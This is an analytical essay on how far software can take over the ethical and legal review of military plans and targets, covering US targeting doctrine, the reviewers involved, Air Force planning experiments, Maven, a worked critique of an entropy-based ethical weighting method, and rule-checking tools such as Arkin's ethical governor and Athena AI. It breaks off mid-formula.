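# Automating the ethical review of military plans and targets

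## What the ethical review of a military plan consists of, and who does it

The ethical review of a military plan is the process of checking a plan or target for harm, lawfulness and moral acceptability before a commander approves it. In the United States armed forces, intelligence analysts, planners, weapons specialists, lawyers and the commander each do part of this review, usually in the course of other work. An ethical assessment is a finding, by one of these people or by a program, that an option is acceptable or better than another. Armed forces already use decision-support systems, which are software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends one while a person formally decides. How much of the review such software could take over depends on what the reviewers do.

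American forces work from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual that commanders follow unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise.

### From a mission to a list of targets

A plan begins with a mission and guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense. The commander's staff analyses the mission, and the commander states its purpose, the objectives, and the conditions that should hold when the fighting ends. The planners on the staff then develop several alternative plans, called courses of action, compare them, and recommend one to the commander, who chooses among them.

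Suppose the mission is to stop enemy artillery from shelling a town. One course of action would hunt down the guns, a second would bomb the depots that supply them with shells, and a third would send ground troops to push the guns out of range. These plans differ morally before anyone has picked a target. The ground assault puts the force's own soldiers at risk, bombing the depots endangers people who live beside them, and hunting the guns may take weeks while shells keep landing on the town. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders and staffs to consider undesired effects, including civilian harm, when they develop courses of action, but the detailed checks in their manual apply to individual targets.

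Targeting is the process of choosing what to attack and how, then judging the result. The manual divides it into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons and other means, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. Staffs may run some phases at the same time.

A target enters the process when somebody nominates it. Analysts open an electronic folder on it and, once they have gathered enough intelligence, add it to a list of candidates. The commander may then ask national intelligence agencies to vet the target, which means checking that it is what the analysts think it is. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of misidentification or a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would strain the agencies and take effort away from the doubtful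 cases.

In the next step, validation, a board checks that the target serves the commander's objectives and explicitly checks that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when and how they may use force). Validated targets go on one of two lists, depending on whether restrictions apply to them. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, religious sites, embassies and other protected places. The commanders of the air, land and sea forces propose targets from the validated lists for a coming period, the staff merges their proposals into one ranked list, and the overall commander approves, changes or rejects it.

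Specialists match weapons to each target and estimate each weapon's effects on the target and its surroundings. They use a fixed method to estimate collateral damage, which is unintended harm to people and things that are not lawful targets, and to produce casualty figures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that nobody is to decide on a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process", or on casualty estimates alone. If the concern about civilian harm exceeds the criteria for that theatre of war, the Secretary of Defense or the President makes the decision. Before the attack, staff check again that the target still matters and is where they thought it was. Afterwards they assess the damage, including harm to civilians.

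### What the law requires, and what it leaves open

Distinction is the legal duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object counts as a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can become a military objective when enemy troops take up positions in it, and can stop being one when they leave. The definition leaves room for interpretation. The United States, for example, also counts objects that help an enemy to sustain a war, although the treaty definition does not mention them.

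Proportionality is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. People whom the enemy uses as human shields still count as civilians in this comparison, provided they take no direct part in hostilities. Because the test uses expected harm, a strike that kills a family can be lawful if the commander honestly believed, after feasible checks, that the house was empty. When the Department of Defense updated its Law of War Manual under Secretary Lloyd Austin, it affirmed that commanders may act on good-faith assessments of the information available at the time. A collateral damage estimate supplies only the civilian side of the comparison, and people disagree about whether a program could compute the rest.

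Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying that the target is military. Todd Huntley was a Navy judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer who advises commanders, until 2020. In Lawfare's *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process*, he describes asking the staff whether another weapon could meet the commander's objective with less harm, and whether any further precaution was feasible.

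A commander who has met all these requirements may still have several lawful options. One might be expected to kill two civilians, while another would probably kill none but expose a dozen soldiers to an ambush. The duty of precaution narrows the choice by requiring the commander to look for feasible ways to spare civilians, but it does not settle how much danger soldiers should accept to protect them, or whether a lawful target is worth striking at all.

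The Army has tried to teach this kind of judgement. Its 1999 leadership manual gave soldiers a four-step model: define the problem, know the relevant rules, develop and evaluate courses of action, and choose the one that best represents Army values. Kem (2006), in *The Use of the "Ethical Triangle" in Military Ethical Decision Making*, objected that in a real dilemma both sides have moral support, as when the short term conflicts with the long term or an individual's claim conflicts with the community's. Knowing the rules does not resolve such a conflict. Kem, who taught at the Army's Command and General Staff College, proposed testing each option by principle, by consequences and by what a person of good character would do, and then looking for an option nobody had thought of. This may be a fair description of how conscientious officers decide, but it is not a formula, because the leader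 must use discretion when the tests disagree.

Official procedure also allows for restraint beyond what the law requires. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany noted that something may be on the no-strike list for policy reasons alone, so attacking it would not always be unlawful.

### The reviewers

The commander sets the objectives and the acceptable level of risk, and approves the result. This gives the commander more influence over civilian harm than any later check, because the staff looks for targets that serve the objectives. Huntley argues in Lawfare that the most useful reform would be to make reducing civilian harm an objective of every operation.

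Targeting analysts and intelligence officers establish what the target is, what it does for the enemy, and what a given weapon would do to it. Judge advocates check that work against the law. According to Lawfare, they do this mainly by asking how old the intelligence is, how reliable the source is, and what specific facts connect the building to the enemy. They have no veto. Huntley also insists that a lawyer who waits in an office for questions has failed, because legal advice is a guess unless the adviser understands the mission and the estimates. The routine presence of lawyers is fairly new. A former Israeli military lawyer recalled in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* that a lawyer in an operational planning meeting was "unheard of" in the 1990s.

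Civilian-protection staff are specialists who study the civilian surroundings of a target and advise on how to reduce harm. Fadel and Bowman explain in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* that these specialists watch who goes in and out of a building to tell a headquarters from a school, count the civilians nearby, and ask whether a smaller bomb would be enough. The Pentagon created most of these posts after years of civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. CIVIC (2024), which works to protect civilians in conflict, found nearly all of 166 positions filled, but later cuts left only about two dozen people. The specialists have a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon runs within the Army under a federal statute, according to the Department of War's *2025 CP CoE Annual Report* (2026). Civil affairs officers also advise on protecting civilians.

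Chaplains have the least defined role. The U.S. Army's training circular *TC 1-05* (2005) tells them that they may at times advise commanders on the moral dimensions of a planned action. It adds that Army schools teach the just war tradition, the body of thought on when and how one may fight, although the tradition is not Army doctrine. The joint manual's description of targeting roles includes the judge advocate but not the chaplain, so the only adviser whose subject is morality itself has no set point in the process at which to give advice.

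### Weeks or minutes

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance and can take weeks or months, while dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations. The International Committee of the Red Cross treats available time and urgency as the main difference between the two. Huntley says the dynamic process takes several hours or, in some cases, a few minutes. He wrote in Lawfare in 2022 that the vast majority of American targeting in the previous two decades was dynamic.

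The legal standard stays the same for fleeting targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same diligence but accept that analysts may not describe these targets in as much detail. A strike cell, the round-the-clock team that handles such attacks, includes a lawyer and most of the other experts, who have to work with whatever intelligence and weapons are available. Review is even more limited in self-defence strikes, where the highest-ranking person on the ground may call in an attack that would otherwise need a general's approval, often without a formal collateral damage estimate.

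ISRF's *Almost divine power* (2021) cites a Human Rights Watch study which found that time-sensitive (dynamic) strikes tend to cause more civilian casualties than pre-planned (deliberate) ones. Haste seems to be part of the reason, but probably not all of it. Deliberate targets are often military objects such as bases and tanks, whereas dynamic targets are more often fighters in cities and civilian buildings, where an attack would be riskier for civilians even with a month to prepare.

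### Four tasks, and a depot near a clinic

Whatever the timetable, the review comes down to four tasks:

- finding the facts;
- checking them against rules;
- weighing harms against aims;
- deciding, and answering for the decision.

In the example of the shelled town, the commander chooses to cut off the guns' ammunition. Analysts nominate a warehouse as a target because they believe it is an ammunition depot. The district's only clinic is 120 metres away.

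**Finding the facts.** Intelligence analysts report that trucks deliver shells at night. Civilian-protection staff watch the clinic for a week and find it crowded until noon, with a dozen people sleeping there. Targeting analysts estimate fifteen civilian deaths from one large bomb at midday and two from a pair of small bombs at three in the morning. But the trucks may carry flour, and analysts who expect ammunition will tend to see it. The inquiries that Lawfare summarises attribute civilian deaths to missing or mistaken information, made worse by confirmation bias. The standard estimate is also not designed to account for passers-by or secondary explosions. If the building is full of artillery shells, a secondary explosion could destroy the clinic when the bomb alone would only have broken its windows.

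**Checking the rules.** The judge advocate asks whether the warehouse is a military objective, whether the clinic is on the no-strike list, what precautions are feasible, and whether this commander has the authority to approve the expected harm. This check can fail if the list is out of date and shows the clinic at its old address, or if the lawyer clears the night attack while the pilots prepare to fly at noon. Proportionality is also a rule, but applying it goes beyond this task because it requires weighing the expected civilian harm against the anticipated military advantage.

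**Weighing harms against aims.** The commander can strike at three in the morning, try to ambush the trucks on the open road, or wait ten days for the clinic to move its patients. The shelling kills about one resident a day, so waiting might save two people beside the depot but let ten die in the town. An ambush would spare the clinic but put soldiers in danger and might miss most of the shells. The staff advises, and a chaplain might too, but the commander decides. The most likely mistake is to leave out whatever no one has counted. If the clinic burns, for example, people will die over the following months for lack of treatment, and no one has estimated how many.

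**Making and explaining the decision.** The commander gives the order and has to be able to explain it later to superiors, investigators and perhaps the families. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that intelligence agencies clarify the risk of a strike through their advice but do not share that risk. This task fails when the depot is the thirty-first item on a long list and the commander treats the lawyer's lack of objection as a decision already made. It also fails if nobody can explain afterwards why a strike at three o'clock seemed acceptable.

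If analysts had spotted the trucks only twenty minutes before they were due to leave, all four tasks would still have been necessary. But no one could have watched the clinic for a week, and the weighing might have taken only as long as a radio call.

Computers already help with the fact-finding, since collateral damage estimates draw on computer models. The dispute is over which of the four tasks software can take over, and whether the people who used to do those tasks must still take part in the review.

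## The case for letting software assess the options

On the most ambitious view, software can take over much of the weighing as well as the fact-finding. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose that people set the ethical standards in advance, a program apply them to thousands of possible plans, and a commander choose among the few it returns. All three work at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, and the U.S. Department of Defense paid for part of the research. They argue that stopping a large simulation so that a person can judge every ethical choice would defeat the purpose of running it, and that no staff could keep up.

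The argument depends on four assumptions: planning takes a lot of skilled labour, machines can produce more plans than people can inspect, time matters, and a program applies the same standard to every plan.

### More plans than anyone can read

Park, Shim and Kim (2026) argue in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that planning has outgrown human staffs. Before a staff can recommend a course of action, it has to predict what the enemy will do and test each plan in a wargame. A wrong prediction can ruin everything that follows. Park and colleagues, who work in South Korean defence and university research, say that faster movement, longer weapon ranges and more sensors have enlarged this job while armies have lost personnel. They want software to support the whole planning phase, though they concede that there is little public evidence of how well complete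 systems of this kind perform.

Much of the work is collecting information. The United States military finds, ranks and processes targets with Palantir's Maven Smart System. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and founding director of the programme behind it, said that before such software people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. His remark appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, along with a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

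Programs can now write the plans too. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, which uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A commander enters the mission as text or images and gets courses of action back within seconds.

The U.S. Air Force compared software with people in its DASH experiments in Las Vegas. In DASH 2, in July 2025, the task was to match weapons to targets. Human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025), although not all of the software's plans would have worked. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. An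 officer who spent one minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to read one company's output.

In DASH 3, that September, the best program produced plans in less than a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under pressure, and the participants worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The company with the best result had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings so that its program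 could read them. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners. In the Air Force's model, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. An experienced staff on familiar ground would probably do much better than 48 percent. But these caveats hardly weaken the point about volume, since 6,000 solutions an hour is too many to read even if a third of them are useless.

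The Air Force judged the plans on whether they would work. Ohlund said the programs considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, among other things. The published results include no score for lawfulness or civilian harm.

That omission helps the case for automating ethical assessment. Once a program has produced 300 plans for one problem, something has to discard nearly all of them before a commander looks. If the program ranks them on fuel and time alone, it may discard the one plan that would have spared the clinic, and no lawyer or civilian-protection specialist will know that plan existed. Including even a crude measure of civilian harm in the ranking might keep it. Kem hoped that officers would look for an option nobody had thought of when their principles conflict, and a large search could help find one. For the depot near the clinic, it might find a bend in the road where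 the trucks pass no houses.

This seems to be the best argument for the view. It shows that ethical measures belong in the filter, but not that they are good enough for people to stop reading the plans that pass.

### What faster planning is for

People can die while a plan is being prepared. In the shelled town, three extra days of planning would mean about three more deaths. Speed also matters when a target is about to move. If the trucks leave in 20 minutes and planning takes 19, the lawyer and everyone else have one minute left. If software drafts the plan in one minute, the staff can spend the remaining 19 finding out who is in the clinic.

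People also plan worse in a hurry. Both sides in DASH 3 received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the humans often forgot or misremembered them when planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists a lighter mental load and faster decisions among the usual arguments for using language models in military planning.

Commanders decide whether reviewers get the time that software saves. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If twenty people split those targets equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

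In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what had been possible before. The campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). These figures suggest that much of the time the software saved went into striking more targets. They don't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how the system had performed.

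### One standard for every plan

Human reviewers are inconsistent. An officer at the end of a night shift may approve a strike that she would have questioned when rested, and two lawyers may read the same file differently. A program with fixed rules gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) explain in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. If it makes a mistake, investigators can reproduce it and correct the rule for every later case. These are advantages over a tired person for checks such as comparing coordinates with the no-strike list.

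The advantage shrinks with newer software. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that people often cannot trace how a learning system gets from its input to its output, which makes a faulty rule harder to find. Language models' output also usually depends partly on chance, so the same question can produce two different answers. Even a consistent program may be wrong every time, for example if its map leaves out a clinic.

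*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* observes that military planning rarely has a single correct answer. A program can judge every plan by the same view of how much danger soldiers should accept to protect civilians, but somebody has to choose that view first.

### The claims about staff

If software can assess plans, an armed force might need fewer people to do it. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British training case made with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, Dstl, describes an imagined system intended to "free up multiple staff officer positions" and make a forward headquarters smaller. Nobody has counted the posts or specified which officers would go.

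The case also includes a hypothetical failure in which the system recommends an urgent strike based on flawed data about where civilians are. The commander accepts, and the strike causes excessive casualties without achieving its objective. The proposed safeguards include warnings about uncertain data, alternative courses of action, independent examiners and continuous auditing. Testing and monitoring the system would therefore use up some of the labour it saves.

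CSIS repeats Probasco's claim that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Her team at Georgetown University interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one of the exercises in June 2023.

In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, "filtering down to the lawful valid targets", ranking them, assigning them to firing units and firing. The process therefore included a legal check, but Probasco does not report how many lawyers took part, how well the filtering worked, or by what measure the 20 people equalled the 2003 cell. She also gives no result for ethical review as a whole, such as how well anyone weighed civilian harm against military advantage.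 The units fired at practice targets, so a mistake about who was inside would not have killed anyone.

The figure of 2,000 is doubtful too. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article from the 2003 war, describes the cell that handled urgent targets as a "25-person team". The larger number probably refers to the whole air operations centre, which had 1,966 people on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). The centre ran an air campaign of more than 41,000 flights, including refuelling, transport and reconnaissance. In 30 days it carried out 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other targets that appeared at short notice.

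Comparing the small cell from 2003 with the one in Scarlet Dragon would give a saving of five people. Even that figure would be rough, because the 2003 cell consulted other planners in the centre before an attack, and company engineers worked beside the soldiers in Scarlet Dragon.

The 2003 team also did review work. It estimated collateral damage before a strike, looked for ways to reduce it and reported high-risk cases up the chain of command (Stutz, 2003, *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*). To test whether Maven reduces the number of reviewers an army needs, someone would have to give both kinds of team the same targets in inhabited places and compare what each missed.

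Software probably saves labour in finding the facts. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems and can now do the whole job in one, according to CSIS. The saving could be large, since Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. This is a reason to need fewer people collecting data, but it is little evidence of how many lawyers or civilian-protection specialists a headquarters can do without.

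### Ethical measures that run unattended

Akay and colleagues propose a three-stage method that goes further than any of these systems, because the simulation itself would weigh ethical considerations while it runs.

People first decide which ethical attributes matter, such as the safety of soldiers or of civilians, and design measures for each. They might divide harm to civilians into physical, functional, economic, psychological and social harm. Each measurement then becomes a utility, a score between 0 and 1 where higher is better, and the commander approves the measures. If people cannot find an acceptable measure for a principle, the commander applies that principle personally at the end.

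The program then runs every course of action through many simulated situations. In one the clinic is empty, in another a bus has just arrived, and in a third the depot holds more shells than expected. For each plan and attribute, the program records the mean utility and the variance, which measures how widely the results scatter around the mean. To combine the attributes into one score, it needs a weight for each, which sets how much that attribute counts relative to the others. In earlier methods, a person usually supplies the weights or chooses among all the plans that no other plan beats on every count. Here nobody is present to supply weights, and the authors think choosing among the unbeaten plans becomes unworkable when there are many attributes, so the program calculates the weights from the variances.

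Finally, the program multiplies each mean by its weight, adds the results and gives the commander a few options. Whether choosing among them is a real decision is a separate problem, discussed later.

The paper offers several ways of calculating the weights. The basic one starts with variance shares. For a single attribute, the program divides each plan's variance $v_m$ by the total for all the plans:

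$$p_m = \frac{v_m}{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_M}$$

It then calculates the entropy of those shares, which measures how evenly the plans divide the variance:

$$E = -\sum_m p_m \log_2 p_m$$

With two plans, the entropy is 1 if they have equal shares of the variance and 0 if one plan has all of it. An attribute's weight is its entropy divided by the total entropy of all attributes.

Suppose the simulation compares two ways of cutting off the guns' ammunition and produces these invented results:

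| Plan | A: soldiers' safety | B: civilians' safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb the depot at night | mean 0.9, variance 0.04 | mean 0.5, variance 0.09 |
| Ambush the trucks | mean 0.6, variance 0.04 | mean 0.9, variance 0.01 |

Civilians' safety varies widely under the bombing plan because the depot sometimes explodes and destroys the clinic. For soldiers' safety, the variances are both 0.04, which gives equal shares of 0.5 and an entropy of 1. For civilians' safety, the variances are 0.09 and 0.01, which gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of about 0.47. Dividing each entropy by the total of 1.47 gives soldiers' safety a weight of about 0.68 and civilians' safety about 0.32.

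The bombing plan then scores 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.5, or about 0.77. The ambush scores about 0.70, so the program ranks bombing the depot higher. With equal weights, the ambush would have scored higher, at 0.75 to the bombing plan's 0.70.

### Whether the weights do what the paper intends

Akay and colleagues write that an attribute should not get a high weight if its variance is similar for every course of action. They give the example of risk to the troops, which should count for less if it varies as much in simple ethical situations as in complex ones, because it then does little to tell them apart. But the formula does the opposite, because an even spread produces the highest possible entropy, and the highest entropy gets the largest weight. In the depot example, soldiers' safety gets twice the weight of civilians' safety because its variance is the same under both plans.

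The same thing happens in the paper's example, which ranks two scenarios for using an autonomous weapon, one dominated by the need to protect friendly forces and the other more ethically complex. The variance shares are 0.74 and 0.26 for force protection and 0.2 and 0.8 for proportionality. Force protection has the more even spread and gets a weight of 0.54, compared with 0.46 for proportionality, which puts the first scenario ahead.

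An obvious repair is to subtract each entropy from 1 before calculating the weights. In the paper's example, the weights become about 0.38 and 0.62, and the second scenario moves ahead. But in the depot case, the repaired formula gives civilians' safety a weight of 1 and soldiers' safety a weight of 0, so the program would ignore the danger to the soldiers, which is hard to defend as an ethical judgement. The formula seems to have a deeper problem than a sign error, because how widely a risk's values are spread is poor evidence of how much the risk matters.

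The paper's other two methods also give odd results. In one, an expert predicts how the variance will divide between the options, and an attribute gets more weight the further the simulation departs from the prediction. In the paper's example, proportionality then receives 0.93 of the weight, and the ranking reverses. But if the expert had predicted the shares for proportionality perfectly, its weight would have been zero. The other method compares each attribute's entropy with that of the others. With only two attributes, its formula gives both the same value, so the weights are equal whatever the simulation's results. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that the preferred option is sensitive to the choice of method.

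The basic method also undermines the argument from consistency. Suppose the staff adds a third plan, which is to wait until the clinic has moved its patients. The soldiers stay in camp, so their safety has a mean of 1 and no variance. Civilians' safety has a mean of 0.3, because the shelling goes on, and a variance of 0.05. Adding this plan changes the weights to about 0.45 for soldiers and 0.55 for civilians. The ambush now scores 0.77, the bombing 0.68 and waiting 0.61. The lowest-scoring plan has reversed the order of the other two, even though nothing about them has changed. A fixed set of weights would avoid this.

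Akay and colleagues also say that casualties should weigh less when they remain high in all military scenarios, because they then vary little and contribute less to the decision. This makes some sense, since if every plan would kill 50 civilians, the number of deaths doesn't help anyone choose between them. But a weighted sum already handles that case, because equal harm changes every plan's score by the same amount whatever the weight.

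Lowering the weight given to casualties matters only when the plans differ in how many people they kill. Suppose one plan kills 50 civilians in every simulated situation and another kills 40 in every one. Casualties are consistently high under both plans, but the second kills ten fewer people. Giving casualties less weight here would discount the most certain difference between the plans. And if every plan kills dozens of civilians, the right decision may be to reject them all, but a ranking doesn't include that option.

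The formula doesn't even match the remark. Variance shares don't depend on the overall size of the variances, so values of 0.0001 and 0.0001 produce the same entropy as 0.04 and 0.04. Casualties that hardly changed from one situation to another could therefore receive the largest weight if their fluctuations were equal. If they never changed, the program would have to divide zero by zero.

In response to the general objection that variance is not moral importance, the paper accepts that its weights differ from a person's view of what matters, but argues that the approved measures already contain that view. When commanders approve a measure, they confirm that it is an acceptable proxy and that its range reflects the importance of the ethical dimension. For example, a commander who considers damage to a road a minor matter could let its score run only from 0 to 0.1, while the score for deaths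 runs from 0 to 1.

This would be a good answer if the program simply added up the approved scores, but it multiplies them by the entropy weights, which take no account of the ranges. In the original comparison of two plans for the depot, a commander might have approved scales that counted soldiers' and civilians' safety equally. The program would then have made soldiers' safety count about 2.1 times as much as civilians', without asking the commander.

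The method could also work without a commander making the final decision. Akay and colleagues suggest that an autonomous weapon could run its own simulations, derive the weights and decide whether to fire, with or without a person first saying what matters.

This argument assumes that someone has already found measures fine enough to capture the ethical implications of a decision. The paper acknowledges this assumption and the difficulty of estimating the casualties and military effects needed to judge proportionality. It leaves indicators for proportionality to future work. In its example, the weapon already has a reliable proportionality score, and its sensors have detected no civilians in the area.

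## The case for software that helps reviewers without replacing them

A more modest proposal gives software the first two tasks of review, finding facts and checking them against rules, and has it warn people when something looks wrong. People still weigh the harms and decide. On this view, an armed force still needs its lawyers and civilian-protection staff, and perhaps more of them, because better information gives them more to consider.

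Thorne (2020) argues in *Warriors and War Algorithms* that soldiers have a moral duty to minimise the harm they can foresee, so a tool that helps them foresee more should help them spare more people. Thorne, a U.S. Air Force officer writing at the Naval War College, concludes that the most ethical arrangement for now is a human analyst working with a program that identifies targets and predicts the results of a strike. He cites Lucas Kunce, a Marine veteran whose team killed a civilian holding a shoe because they thought he was throwing a grenade. Kunce believes better software might have saved the man.

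But better facts don't settle every case. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was flying one of two F-16s above an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from a town. Bombing the firing positions would have been lawful, but he and his wingman held off because the bombs would also have destroyed neighbouring buildings and the enemy fire was doing little damage, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* A gunship destroyed the positions 15 minutes later. Software might have estimated how many people were in those buildings, but someone would still have had to decide whether the convoy could wait.

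### Checking rules, from the ethical governor to Athena AI

Researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech with the first working program for ethical machine reasoning, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). The group built its "ethical governor" in 2009 for armed robots. It sits between the part of the robot that chooses an action and the part that fires, and it works in four steps:

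1. When the robot proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor and mission data into statements such as "the target is near a hospital".
2. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an order that requires the attack, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys. If there is none, the robot doesn't fire.
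4. It searches the available weapons and aiming points for the combination that harms bystanders least, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too high for the target's importance.

In one simulation, a robot aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries counted as protected cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor found an aiming point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

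In the taxi case, the governor checked rules and also determined how much harm was too much, using a table that matched five levels of military importance with four levels of collateral damage. The table allowed no collateral damage for the least important targets and the highest level for the most important. The entries were placeholders, but in a real system, whoever filled them in would settle the proportionality of future attacks without knowing the facts of each case, such as who was in the taxi. Someone who holds the middle view can accept the governor's prohibitions but has to leave the proportionality judgment to a person who knows the case.

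*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies a weakness in the prohibitions too, which is that a robot has to classify a situation correctly before it can apply any coded rule. A ban on attacking hospitals does not protect a hospital that the robot has classified as a barracks. Arkin's group assumed that sufficiently accurate recognition would eventually be possible. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and get "little or no feedback", so he did not know whether the Pentagon would use his.

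The Australian company Athena AI built a checker that warns a human operator instead of restraining a robot. The software scans images for protected symbols, non-combatants, injuries and signs of surrender, and alerts the operator to people and objects that must not be attacked. It also displays its confidence in each label and the probability of blast damage.

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers chose the rules. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios in which people had to make hard decisions based on limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and human-factors experts then worked out how software might support the law of war in such cases, and produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews the framework every six months against the classifier's performance, changes in the law and advice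 from weapons reviewers. The team also keeps a table of ethical risks that lists who must deal with each one and by when.

The regular review is sensible, since a checker can go wrong when the law changes or when people in a new region dress differently from those in its training images. But Bornstein worked for Athena AI, and several of his co-authors worked for the research centre that helped develop it. They describe a careful design process and leave much of the testing for later.

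In 2024 Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues at the University of New South Wales in Canberra tested whether labels of this kind change what people do (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). They showed trainee officers short videos of a person approaching friendly soldiers. The trainees had to shoot if the person pulled out a weapon and hold fire if the person pulled out a camera or phone. Some videos had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The researchers wrote the labels themselves to imitate software such as Athena AI's.

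The labels made no statistically significant difference, either for the 54 participants who saw clear footage or for the 27 who saw blurred footage. In the blurred clips, participants did slightly better with wrong labels (72.2 percent correct) than with right ones (69.4 percent). In a case close to Kunce's shoe, when the person in the clear footage held an unusually shaped camera instead of a rifle, the estimated chance of a correct decision fell from about 94 percent to 32 percent. A label ought to prevent this sort of mistake, yet correct labels had no measurable effect. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after the first error.

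These scenes were easy in that each lasted about 20 seconds and participants felt little urgency. A tired operator watching a crowd might rely on labels much more, which could help or harm. Still, an accurate warning can only protect people if the person who sees it acts on it.

Athena AI's software has since become more closely tied to weapons. The American company SightLine bought the firm in 2025, and Unmanned Systems Technology's *SightLine Acquires AI-Enabled Computer Vision Specialist* (2025) lists fire control among the software's uses. Australian controllers who direct air strikes have used it in dynamic targeting scenarios, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*. A campaigning article, Transcend Media Service's *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare*, says companies now advertise it as part of an armed autonomous ground vehicle. The owner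 of a program that can tell a medic from a rifleman decides whether it helps operators spare medics or find riflemen.

### Searching for protected sites

Palantir sells a tool called the Collateral Concern Check, which looks for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites around a proposed target. The user sets a radius and chooses the data sets, and the software searches them for sites within that radius. The search always includes the global No Strike List. Commanders decide which other lists to add and how many times to repeat the check before a strike.

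A companion program, Target Workbench, can use AI to look for civilians in material that no one has put into a database, such as aid workers' reports, photographs and social media posts. The targeting officer confirms or rejects each finding, and later checks can include the confirmed ones. Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a manual process could hardly use such material at the speed of modern targeting.

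Suppose an analyst runs the check on the suspected ammunition depot with a 500-metre radius. The No Strike List is current, so the search finds the clinic 120 metres away, but it leaves people to weigh the risk to the clinic. Civilian-protection staff can then watch the building, and the commander can choose the safer night attack or look for another way to stop the shells.

Now suppose the clinic opened in a former shop last month and nobody has added it to the list. The analyst runs the same search and gets no results, so nobody watches the building or has a reason to strike at night rather than at midday. When the lawyer asks whether there are protected sites nearby, the analyst truthfully answers that the search found none. The strike goes ahead at midday with the large bomb. The software has worked as its makers intended, but its output is the same as it would be if there were no protected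 sites nearby.

How reassuring a clean result is depends on two things the search doesn't measure. Let $b$ be the share of targets that really have a protected site inside the radius, and $c$ the chance that the data include that site. If each target has at most one such site and the search makes no other errors, the chance that a clean result conceals one is:

$$P(\text{site} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{b(1-c)}{1-bc}$$

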